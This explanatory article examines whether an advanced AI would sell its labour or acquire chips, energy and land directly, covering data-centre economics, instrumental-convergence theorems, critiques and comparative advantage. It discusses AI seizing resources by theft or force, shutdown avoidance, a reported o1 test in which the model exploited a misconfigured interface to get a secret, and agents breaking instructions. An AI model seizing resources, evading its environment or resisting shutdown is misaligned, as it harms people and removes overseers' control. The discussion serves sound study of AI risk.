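# Would advanced AI sell its labour or acquire resources directly? Economic models of what AI agents need

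## What AI systems run on and who pays for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that run on physical machines, which somebody has to build, power, cool and repair. Economists and AI researchers have asked how an advanced AI would obtain these things if it pursued its own goals instead of following instructions from a company or a user. It might sell its work, as most people do, or get energy, chips and materials more directly. The choice would matter a good deal to the people who hold those resources now. Researchers draw on older areas of economics, such as the theories of trade, wages and conflict over property, and on newer work about machines that can do most of what human workers do.

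An AI system that wants more compute, meaning chips and the time and power to run them, can get it in three ways. The first is exchange, in which the system gives the holder something the holder accepts. For example, it could write software for a client and rent chips with the fee. The second is own production, in which the system runs the mines, power plants, factories or data centres that supply compute. The third is seizure, in which the system takes compute from a holder without consent, by force, fraud or theft. A program that breaks into other people's computers to use their processors is a small, familiar example. Own production and seizure count as direct acquisition, as opposed to selling labour.

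Owning productive capital lies between selling labour and taking resources from others. An AI that owned a power plant would not need an employer to keep its chips running, so it would be as independent of customers as a thief is. But it would first have to get the plant, most likely by buying it, in which case nobody would lose anything without agreeing to. Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) distinguishes only between machines that respect property rights and machines that don't. Those that do can start with an endowment or accumulate resources, for example by being more productive or more patient than people, while those that don't can extract income through superior intelligence or use brute force, and Korinek gives the computer virus as an example.

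### The physical inputs

Most AI runs in data centres, buildings full of computers that serve users over a network. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, lists what they contain in *Energy demand from AI*: servers and storage in racks, networking equipment, cooling, batteries to bridge a power cut, a backup generator, a grid connection, and lighting and office equipment for the staff on site. People still replace the failed parts, and people also work in the chip factories, power stations and mines that data centres depend on.

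Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours used worldwide, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Much of the data centres' share went to email, video and banking rather than AI, but consumption in AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in the year. The IEA's central projection for data centres in 2030 was 950 terawatt-hours. Its newest figure is roughly 1,000, according to Euronews' November report *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

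Electricity is only one of the inputs in short supply. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last at least until the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. By 2027, a single server rack the size of a refrigerator could have the peak power demand of 65 households, and its operator would have to remove as much heat as 30 gas boilers produce. The power electronics depend on minerals from a few producers, notably China. *Key questions on energy and AI*, by the IEA analyst Kauf (2026), also lists transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines and advanced packaging, the step that joins several chips into one unit, as bottlenecks. Some of these take years to clear. Land is plentiful by comparison, but developers are selective about where they build. Of the 21 large AI sites that companies are building in the United States, all but two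 lie no more than 65 kilometres from a city with 100,000 or more inhabitants.

The three routes do not suit all these inputs equally well. Power is the easiest input for a data centre to produce itself. American developers who cannot get a grid connection are already planning on-site gas plants, and the IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plant may be feeding data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Even this is expensive, because a reliable supply requires 30% to 70% more on-site capacity than the data centre's demand. No company makes advanced chips from ore to finished server, so an AI that wanted to leave the market altogether would have to reproduce a supply chain that spans several continents. Computing time is probably the easiest input to steal, because an intruder can take it over a network, which is impossible with physical equipment such as electrical transformers.

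### Who pays

Today's AI systems own none of the chips, data centres or electricity they run on. Users pay a subscription, or a fee that depends on how much text the model processes. The developer pays much of that money to a cloud company, which buys the chips and signs the power contracts, or builds data centres itself. When revenue doesn't cover the costs, shareholders and lenders fund the difference.

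Capital spending by the largest technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected it to rise a further 75% in 2026. Five of these companies now invest more than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas. *Follow the CAPEX*, by the industry commentator Fitzgerald (2026), totals what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft told investors in October at $720 to $740 billion for 2026, up from roughly $250 billion in 2024. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the total could reach $828 billion with a fifth company included. These sums overstate spending on AI because they include other investment, such as Amazon's warehouses. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter.

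Income has not kept up. Fitzgerald found that the four companies had $62 billion left after running costs and investment over the twelve months to September, 70% less than a year earlier, and Google's figure for the latest quarter was negative. According to the IEA, the companies can no longer fund data centres from their own balance sheets alone, and the pace of building will depend on the returns investors expect. So the supply of compute to AI systems is growing because the companies and their investors expect customers to pay for the results.

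An AI system does not currently have to obtain its own resources. Somebody else buys its inputs because they find it worthwhile, and the supply stops when they stop paying. This is also true of agents that shop with a user's money, because the money remains the user's. AI systems would have to choose between trading for resources, producing them and seizing them only if they came to control resources themselves, whether through legal ownership or because nobody could take the machines back.

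### What a body and a chip need

Upkeep is economists' term for the resources a person or machine needs to keep existing. For people, it is usually called subsistence. A human body on 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on just under 100 watts, about as much as an old light bulb. An AI accelerator, a chip specialised for AI arithmetic, needs several times that. Nvidia's H100 draws up to 700 watts and newer models draw more than 1,000, not counting the power used for cooling.

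A person uses far more land than an AI chip does, even though the human body runs on less power. The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland for some 8.2 billion people, or a fifth of a hectare each, plus more than twice that area of pasture. A solar farm yields roughly 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so one person's share of cropland could produce about 20 kilowatts, enough to run more than twenty H100s with their cooling. These figures are rough, but more precise ones would not close the gap. Crops typically store less than one per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, and solar panels convert much more. If machines and people ever competed for the same land, the human body's low wattage would be a poor guide to who could pay more for it.

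A chip's power draw is a poor guide to the power used per job, because one accelerator can serve many users and a large model may occupy several accelerators. The IEA reports that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, while agents and other new uses can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text. Kauf plots text generation on a scale that ends at 0.4 watt-hours a query and agentic tasks on one that ends at 60. A human body uses 60 watt-hours in 36 minutes, whether the person is working or asleep. Perhaps the more important difference is that an owner can switch off an idle chip at almost no cost, but a person out of work still has to eat.

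Electricity also costs less than replacing the chips that use it. Google told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and its data centres seven to 40, according to Fitzgerald. An accelerator that cost $30,000 and lasted six years would lose $5,000 of value a year. Running continuously at 700 watts, it would use about 6,100 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost roughly $500 at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. Most of the cost of maintaining an AI system is therefore the cost of replacing hardware, which comes from the part of the supply chain that is hardest to copy.

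Human bodies still use far more energy in total than computers do. At 100 watts each, some 8.2 billion people use about 820 gigawatts. The world's data centres averaged around 55 gigawatts in 2025, a fifteenth as much.

### Four terms for what things are worth

Anyone who buys these inputs pays a market price, which economists explain partly through marginal product, the extra output gained from one more unit of an input. If a café hires a third barista and sells twenty more cups an hour as a result, those cups are the barista's marginal product. In a competitive market, the barista's wage tends towards the value of those cups. A sixth barista would add very little if they all had to share one coffee machine.

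Opportunity cost is what someone gives up by using a resource for one purpose instead of its best alternative. A plumber who spends Saturday painting the kitchen saves a painter's bill but loses a day of plumbing fees, and those lost fees are the opportunity cost of painting. An hour on an accelerator also has an opportunity cost, because its owner cannot run two jobs on it at full speed.

A fixed factor is an input whose supply nobody can expand, such as plots on a particular beach. Turbines and memory chips are scarce in 2026, but their supply is fixed for a few years at most, since manufacturers can build more factories. Land is a fixed factor, and some models treat energy as one too. In his lecture *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek describes land as the bottleneck for most of history. The Industrial Revolution made labour the bottleneck instead, and AI may reverse that if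 it makes labour reproducible.

Economists use "rent" to mean income from owning a scarce input, as opposed to income from work. If a new railway line doubles the number of visitors to a beach, someone who owns land there can charge more without doing anything. The distinction matters for AI because a person whose work had lost its value could still live on rent from land, and a machine that owned land could support itself the same way.

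### Counting what machines absorb

National accounts already record what goes into machines, but under a different name from human consumption. Ordinary economics treats people as agents who consume and machines as objects in which people invest. Korinek (2019), in the Darden School of Business paper *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, proposed treating both as entities that absorb spending to maintain, improve or multiply themselves and that supply services in return. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek writes, adding that the economic function is the same. Korinek's formal model, in which people and machines compete for resources, starts from this symmetry.

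The accounting relabels official US figures for the second quarter of 2018, at annual rates. Gross domestic product (GDP) was $20.4 trillion. Consumption ($13.9 trillion, or 68% of GDP) counts as human absorption, investment ($3.6 trillion, or 18%) as machine absorption, and government spending (17%) as shared. The shares add up to more than 100% because the country imported more than it exported. On the income side, Korinek assigns 84% of gross national product to humans, as national income, and the other 16%, or $3.3 trillion, to machines. The mach
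 share equals the wear and tear on existing capital. It is nearly as large as investment, so most of what machines absorbed in 2018 went into maintaining the existing capital stock.

The 18% figure is rough, with errors in both directions. Investment in the national accounts includes new houses, shops and offices as well as machines. But Korinek also warns of severe under-measurement, because firms book most of what intelligent machines absorb as a running expense. For example, statisticians treat a search company's electricity as an intermediate good, something used up in making another product, so they count it only as part of the value of what the company sells. An opinion piece in the International Monetary Fund's magazine (IMF, 2026) makes a similar complaint about semiconductors, which the accounts also class as intermediate goods.

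A machine can absorb resources without controlling them. A combine harvester absorbs steel, diesel and a mechanic's time, but its owner gets the grain. The output of every machine in the 2018 accounts likewise went to its owner, so the 18% measures what people chose to spend on machines for their own reasons.

The figures also predate the present boom. The Darden School of Business put technology companies' spending on server farms at $20 billion in 2018. Four companies plan to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026. That is a broader measure, and some of the money goes abroad, but it equals more than 2% of US GDP, which is somewhat over $30 trillion.

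## Why a goal-directed AI would want more resources

Several researchers have argued since 2007 that an AI acting on its own goals, unlike the machines in the 2018 accounts, would have its own reasons to gather energy, chips and materials. In most of their work, the AI's goal is a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, and the AI chooses the actions with the highest expected number. Such a system "wants" more chips only in the sense that it expects a higher number with them than without them. Getting chips would be an instrumental goal, one the system pursues because it helps achieve other goals.

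### Omohundro's resource drive

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share a few drives, meaning tendencies that persist unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. One is a drive to acquire resources, because almost any goal takes some physical and computational resources, and an agent with more of them can usually do better. In a conference talk about the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy (energy that can do work) and matter. An AI could have this drive without being greedy. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that an AI without human appetites would still have to do the work of securing matter and energy.

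Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose utility function rewards winning chess games against good players. It could use more computing power to search for moves, and money to buy chess books and hire tutors. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he adds that such a system would prefer to get resources early, because it could then use them for longer and keep others from using them. If others already hold the resources, it could get them by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder".

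Trade comes first in that list, yet Omohundro's chess robot breaks into computers and robs banks, because nothing in its utility function counts against harming people. But the lack of any such penalty doesn't show that robbery would pay better than giving chess lessons. A bank robber runs risks that a teacher doesn't, and Omohundro himself relies on such risks when he proposes laws and enforcement for AI systems, alongside cooperative goals. His argument gives good reason to expect an AI to want resources, but much less reason to expect it to steal them.

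### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) express the argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions, each in some state. At each time step, the agent chooses an action in each region, and that action and the region's current state determine its next state. The agent has a set of resources, which it can divide among the regions or keep in reserve. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there, and each action returns a set of resources that may be larger or smaller than the set allocated. Resources can include energy, matter, a technology or the means to travel into space.

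The agent's utility depends on the final state of the universe and is a sum of separate scores, one for each region:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

If a region's score is the same whatever happens there, the agent is indifferent to that region. Events in one region can still affect the others, but only through the resources the agent moves between them.

A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action returns at least the resources it used and at least one action returns something new. An AI would have a cheap lunch if it lent some idle chips to a client and got them back with a fee. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which eventually produce as much energy as it took to make them. Strictly, panels fit the definition only if a single time step is long enough for them to produce that much energy.

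Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i. Let b be a plan for all the other regions, and let c be a cheap lunch in region i that uses only resources that b leaves unused.

Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens in some region. By Theorem 1, if the agent has an optimal strategy, then it has one that gathers resources in that region. Adding this gathering to an optimal strategy leaves the score unchanged, because what happens in the region doesn't affect the score and extra resources never hurt. The result is weak because the agent might do just as well by leaving the region alone.

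**Theorem 2.** Let u be the highest score the agent can reach in the other regions without anything from region i. If c supplies the resources that b needs, and U(b) > u, then every optimal strategy gathers resources in region i.

Region i contributes the same constant, k, whatever the agent does there. An agent that harvests the region and follows b scores U(b) + k, while one that takes nothing from the region scores at most u + k, which is less. Leaving the region alone therefore cannot be optimal.

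**Theorem 3.** Now suppose the agent cares about region i to a limited extent, and let Δuᵢ be the difference between its highest and lowest possible scores there. If U(b) > u + Δuᵢ, every optimal strategy still gathers resources in the region, because the agent can lose at most Δuᵢ there and gains more than that elsewhere.

Theorems 2 and 3 guarantee only one resource-gathering action in the region, and it might be modest. They also don't specify how the agent gets the resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the word "seizing", but define it as any action that enlarges the agent's pool, so it includes earning a fee as well as theft.

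### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares then built a toy universe in which an agent takes many actions. Each region is a row of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X (disorder). At each step, the agent can burn one bit per region, which permanently turns a 0 or 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. The agent gives each region a weight and tries to end with the largest weighted number of 1s.

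In a simple example, an agent starts with no energy and there are two regions of three bits each. The home region starts as 000 and has weight 1. Region h starts as 101 and has weight w, which is initially zero. If the agent stays out of region h, it has to burn one home bit to flip another, so it can end with at most a single 1. If it burns all three bits in region h, it gains three units of energy and can flip every home bit. It then scores 3 instead of 1, so Theorem 2 applies with U(b) = 3 and u = 1. The 0 in region h yields as much energy as either 1, so the agent would gain the same amount from burning any other pattern there, even one that mattered to someone living in the region.

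The result changes as the agent gives region h more weight:

| Weight of region h | Home region at the end | Region h at the end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 111 | XXX | 3 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | two 1s and an X | 1X1 | 2 + 2w |
| Above 1 | one 1 and two Xs | 111 | 1 + 3w |

In this example Δuᵢ is 3w, so Theorem 3 guarantees some burning in region h as long as w is below two thirds. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the agent in fact keeps burning the region's 0 until w reaches 1. The original 101 does not survive at any weight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that people in such a region would probably fare badly either way, because an indifferent agent strips the region and an agent that cares about it remakes it to suit its own values. They accept that an agent with the right values would improve the region in ways people wanted.

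### When the agent would trade

Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite Waser and Hall, who argued that intelligent machines would behave well because cooperation would benefit them. Waser held that trade and collaboration help with almost any goal, and Hall appealed to gains from trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that the agent takes whichever action brings it the most resources, so it trades only while trade yields more than force or other means. They think trade may well be the easiest way to get resources from people as long as the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. If a machine could gain far more by rearranging the region where humans live, and no one could stop it, it would do so.

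Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model has a single agent, so it can't be used to work out how likely victory must be before force becomes the better choice. That requires a model with two parties. Other people and AIs appear only as part of how a region responds, and the agent must be able to predict that response. The model also assumes that the agent finds the best of all feasible strategies, which no real system can do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their results may have little bearing on what a particular limited algorithm would find.

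The model also places the agent outside the universe it acts on. The agent uses energy to flip bits but needs none to exist, so the model leaves out upkeep. An AI that had to pay for power and replacement chips would want resources even if its goals were modest. Its hardware would be as vulnerable to attack as anyone else's, so it would have something to lose in a fight.

### Plentiful resources elsewhere

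Tipler argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an agent could use the asteroids and the Earth as well. It would have reason to take the Earth's resources if they were worth more than the resources spent taking them. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds around 100 million joules. The plants and animals therefore hold only about ten days' worth of sunlight, so the land itself would be worth more.

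In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates how much sunlight an AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose by leaving the Earth alone. The Earth has a radius r of about 6,400 kilometres and lies at a distance d of 150 million kilometres from the Sun. Its disc has an area of πr², and sunlight at that distance is spread over a sphere of area 4πd², so the Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. An AI that left a gap for this light would give up that share of its energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of $170 billion. Arnault could afford it, but he has no reason to pay unless he wants what the money buys.

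This is a good answer to anyone who thinks abundance alone would protect people, but it also shows how little concern would be enough. If utility rises in proportion to energy, Theorem 3 no longer guarantees any harvesting once the agent's concern for the Earth is worth more than a few ten-billionths of its total income. Resistance or delay would have a similar effect if it meant that taking the Earth used slightly more resources. Yudkowsky accepts that such an AI could keep people alive with almost none of its resources. His argument depends entirely on whether it would want to, and he doesn't believe developers know how to make it care.

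The calculation also assumes that the AI can already enclose the Sun. While its factories were all still on Earth, Earth's land and power would be most of what it could reach, so sparing them would mean giving up a much larger share of its resources.

### Bounded wants

An AI might instead want only a few gigawatts of power. Theorem 2 would no longer apply once the AI had enough, because no plan that used more resources would raise its score. *Instrumental Convergence*, another page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, limits the argument to open-ended preferences that nothing can fully satisfy. The argument therefore depends on whether advanced AI systems would have any such preferences.

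Yudkowsky first replies that developers keep training AI systems to be persistent because persistent systems solve harder problems and earn more money. If OpenAI made an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would call it a failure and build another. His example of persistence is a security test of OpenAI's o1 model, in which the program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control interface and started a new copy of the program with a command that printed the secret text o1 needed.

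In the account Yudkowsky quotes, o1 persisted on a bounded task. It worked around an obstacle to get one piece of text, and there is no sign that it went on to collect computers. Customers want an AI that works hard on their problem and then stops, and they would object to paying for chips it gathered for itself, so commercial pressure favours both effort and restraint. Yudkowsky would answer that restraint is harder to train and might not last in a more capable system. He also notes that some people stop working after their first million, while others, such as Elon Musk, keep going. With enough developers, somebody may build a system that always wants more resources. How much it could get would depend on the other systems and people around it, which a model with one agent can't represent.

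His more technical reply is that a satisficer, an agent that accepts any result above some threshold, could reach that threshold by building an agent that maximises. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same point. But a satisficer could also reach its threshold in many less drastic ways, and the argument gives no reason to expect it to choose this one. An agent whose modest aim was already secure would have little to gain from building a powerful successor that might turn out badly.

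### Thorstad's critique

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to inferring what agents would do from what would be useful to them. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) separates three claims that people often treat as one under the name "instrumental convergence". Goal Realization says that certain things, such as money, would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit says that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would pursue them to such a degree that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

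Thorstad finds the first two theorems of Benson-Tilsen and Soares true but unsurprising, since people also use up things they don't care about, as he does when he grinds coffee beans every morning. Theorem 3 deals with trade-offs, and most people and governments sometimes move resources for good reasons. The theorem would support a prediction of catastrophe only with a further argument that an AI's trade-offs would be extreme. He points out that designers could give the human region of the Bit Universe model a large weight, so that resources flowed towards people.

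In the example above, that happens when w is greater than 1, but region h still ends as 111 instead of 101. A large weight protects people only if the AI also values the right things about their region. Thorstad suggests other remedies, including risk aversion, a ceiling on utility, moral constraints, and multiplying the value of each act by the probability that people would judge it not to be catastrophic.

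Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a related case against a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues. They model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each, and show that under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, the agent does at least as well by keeping more options open. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, so most shufflings favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same theorem, most agents would tend to choose Dreamland. Anyone who finds this absurd, because a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike, must also stop treating the number of options as evidence about shutdown.

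Thorstad also argues that people don't get their values at random. Someone who helps an old lady across the street was not merely lucky to avoid a preference for robbing her, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. Upbringing shaped those values, as training shapes an AI's. This is a fair objection to treating the theorems as forecasts, but it depends heavily on the effects of training, and Thorstad offers little evidence about them. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research. The answer was no, for sensible moral reasons, but a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what a more capable system would do if it had the means.

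### Power without a known goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim. He measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. Suppose one position allows every distribution that another does, as well as small changes to each of them in any direction. Then any agent that maximises expected utility, and isn't indifferent between all outcomes, will prefer the first position, because it can take the best option available in the second and shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Tarsney suggests that extra money, energy or compute could improve an agent's position in this way, though he acknowledges that this is an idealisation.

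All the utilities in his model lie between 0 and 1, so the result covers agents with a ceiling on utility. Such a ceiling is one of Thorstad's remedies, but it does not by itself limit the resources an agent can use. An agent that is 99% sure of getting its favourite outcome could still use more compute to become 99.9% sure. The extra gain is small, though, and a modest risk could outweigh it.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals would choose. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving the others at one sixth each. An agent that would be happy with anything except one bad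 outcome prefers A, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that values only one of the four outcomes prefers B, where its expected utility is 1/2 rather than 1/3.

An AI might have to choose between a steady income from customers and a risky theft. The theft might bring it far more compute, but it could lose its customers and perhaps its existing hardware. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would tempt most agents unless they already expected to do well without it or had to give up a great deal to get it. Instrumental convergence may predict rather little in a world with many strong parties, where nobody can get close to such power.

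### Tests on trained systems

Researchers have begun to test the idea on trained models. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats instrumental convergence as depending on how capable and goal-directed an agent is. It uses saved versions of the OLMo-3 language model from reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. Other models score each response from 0 to 1 for instrumental behaviour, with a cut-off at 0.5. The paper also measures how often two judges agree, because the result depends on their labels.

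*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested AI agents for behaviour such as resisting shutdown and acquiring resources, with 168 samples per model. The agents sometimes broke instructions because this helped them achieve a goal, but this was relatively rare and did not necessarily involve strategic planning against people. The researchers set the agents' tasks, so the low rate is only indirect evidence about an AI with lasting goals of its own.

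## Comparative advantage and its conditions

Hall's appeal to gains from trade, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares rejected, draws on one of the oldest results in economics. Two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. The gains depend on comparative advantage, which a party has in any good it can produce at a lower opportunity cost than the other. If the result applied to AI, a very capable system would have a selfish reason to sell its work to people and buy theirs.

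The best-known version of the argument is in Ricardo's *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). Ricardo supposed that England needed the labour of 100 men for a year to make some cloth and 120 to make some wine, while Portugal needed only 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine. Portugal would still do better to import the cloth, because making the wine for both countries would take 160 men instead of the 170 it needs to make its own cloth and wine. England would make the cloth for both countries with 200 men instead of 220. Economists usually read the example this way. Morales Meoqui, in *The demystification of David Ricardo's famous four numbers*, argues that Ricardo did not intend the numbers to measure gains from trade or to make Portugal the more productive country, but the modern theorem holds on either reading.

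### Hot dogs and buns

Yudkowsky explains the theorem with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. He then argues that the theorem would not protect humanity from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Opportunity cost of one hot dog | 2.25 buns | 1.5 buns |
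| Hours needed without trade | 18 + 8 = 26 | 30 + 20 = 50 |
| Hours needed with trade | 9 + 16 = 25 | 45 + 0 = 45 |

Freedonia is faster at both jobs. But in the six hours it takes to make ten hot dogs, it could bake 22.5 buns, so it gives up 2.25 buns for each hot dog. Sylvania gives up only 15 buns for ten hot dogs, or 1.5 buns each. Sylvania therefore has the comparative advantage in hot dogs, and Freedonia has it in buns. Both countries gain from trading at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog.

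Yudkowsky sets the price at two buns per hot dog. Freedonia spends eight hours baking 30 buns and swaps them for 15 hot dogs, which would have taken it nine hours to make, so it saves one hour. Sylvania spends 15 hours making those hot dogs instead of 20 hours baking the buns, so it saves five.

Freedonia could bargain for a better price. At 1.5 buns per hot dog, it would get 20 hot dogs for its 30 buns and work only 22 hours, while Sylvania would again work 50 hours, as it would without trade. Freedonia can save at most four hours as long as Sylvania is free to refuse the trade.

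If Freedonia became ten times as fast at both jobs, its opportunity costs would stay the same. At the old price, Sylvania would still save five hours, but Freedonia would save only six minutes. So greater ability doesn't eliminate the gain from trade, but it can make the stronger party's share very small in absolute terms.

### Scarce compute

Several economists have used this reasoning to argue that people could keep their jobs even alongside much more capable machines. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. His first example is a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from deals. There is only one of him, which Smith calls a producer-specific constraint. The corresponding constraint on AI is compute. The world has a limited amount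 of compute at any moment, and human brains and muscles don't use any of it.

Smith then supposes that a gigaflop of compute (a measure of processing capacity) could produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, while a human doctor would produce $200. The same gigaflop could produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, so using it in the clinic would waste $1,000. Even though the AI is five times as good a doctor, it is better for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient, which would produce $2,200 in total.

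Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, turns this into a rule for any task j. Let w be the wage, c the cost of a unit of compute, and L(j) and A(j) the amounts of the task that a worker and a unit of compute can do. A firm should use the worker when

w / L(j) < c / A(j)

If an hour of human work costs $20 and a unit of compute costs $100, for example, people keep every task at which a unit of compute does less than five times what a person does in an hour. If AI then became ten times better at everything while prices stayed the same, people would lose many of those tasks. Hendrickson replies that prices would change, because firms would want more compute and less labour. Compute would become more expensive relative to wages until people were again the cheaper choice for some tasks. Starting more AI agents would only add to the demand for compute. He also expects a richer economy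 to divide work more finely and to invent new tasks, some of which would suit people.

Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect that some work would be left for people, but a much weaker reason to expect that work to pay well, because part of the adjustment is a fall in wages relative to compute. Hendrickson accepts that comparative advantage would be little comfort to workers living at subsistence. *On comparative advantage and AGI* says more bluntly that the theorem determines which party should do which task, but not what anyone earns.

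Smith's argument also assumes that people own the AI systems and receive the profits. He separately worries that AI might one day successfully demand ownership of its own means of production. An AI that kept its own earnings would hire people only if they could supply something it wanted. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, built an online tool that divides tasks between people and AI systems by comparative advantage. Lermen objects in *Comparative advantage and AI* that the tool has people making artisan furniture and giving one another therapy, which an AI would have no use for.

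For now, people have a lot that such an AI would want, because they run the chip factories, power stations and mines. An AI that offered engineering work in return for computing time would be in much the same position as Freedonia with its buns. But the hot-dog example assumes that both countries continue to exist, that neither can take the other's inputs, that trade has no transaction costs, and that Freedonia can't use Sylvania's resources to build a better partner. Whether the AI would keep trading depends on whether these assumptions hold between it and people.

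### Workers who have to eat

Yudkowsky's main objection is that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. Sylvania can always feed itself without trade, by working 50 hours, because it has its own fields. If its people rented those fields instead, the owner of a solar farm might offer more for the land than they could earn from it. They would still have a comparative advantage in hot dogs, but they would have nowhere to grow the wheat. Similarly, owners stopped keeping most of their horses once the animals' work no longer covered their upkeep.

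Smith agrees that this could happen with energy, which people and AI both need. AI could become so valuable that its owners bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or food. He gives two partial precedents. Farms take most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and historians think that growing crops for cash worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. But he thinks governments would step in by taxing AI's owners or limiting the resources it uses, because most governments would try to prevent starvation.

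Newman, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, responds that Smith has changed the argument from an economic reason why people would always find work to a prediction that voters and governments wouldn't let them starve. The prediction may well be right, but comparative advantage doesn't support it.

Other defenders argue that people could live on income that doesn't come from work. When asked what would happen if AI systems legally bought up farmland, Barnett answered that automation would create enough wealth to support everyone. He expects people to live on interest, dividends, asset sales, welfare, charity and help from relatives, as well as on jobs such as childcare in which customers may prefer a human. *AGI will not make labor worthless* likewise argues that people will control the wealth AI creates. These are plausible ways to live without a good wage, but most depend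 on people keeping what they own. An AI able to take land or power stations would threaten dividends as well as jobs.

### Taking the fields

The theorem compares trading with being left alone. In Ricardo's example, people who refuse to trade go on feeding and clothing themselves. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* changes the example so that a dictator of England conquers Portugal, and people who refuse may die. The dictator would still want each country to make whatever it made at the lowest opportunity cost, so comparative advantage would still determine who made the wine, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on what the dictator wanted.

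In the hot-dog example, Freedonia saves one hour by trading, but it could instead seize Sylvania's fields. Suppose the fields would save it three hours each time it produced its hot dogs and buns, and that taking and guarding them would require one hour each time. Conquest would then save two hours, so Freedonia would do better to take the fields. If taking and guarding them required two and a half hours, conquest would save only half an hour, and Freedonia would do better to trade.

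Sylvania might protect itself by offering better terms. At 1.5 buns per hot dog, trade saves Freedonia four hours, which is more than it would save by seizing Sylvania's fields, even if nobody defended them. But Sylvania gains nothing at that price. Under threat, it might even work more than 50 hours to keep its land, though the extra work would then be tribute rather than trade.

The weaker party's position looks worse when it also uses resources much less efficiently. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs five joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person trades a video for two hamburgers, the AI spends ten joules making the hamburgers instead of 20 making the video itself. The trade saves the AI ten joules, but it could have made 500 videos with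 the 10,000 joules the person used.

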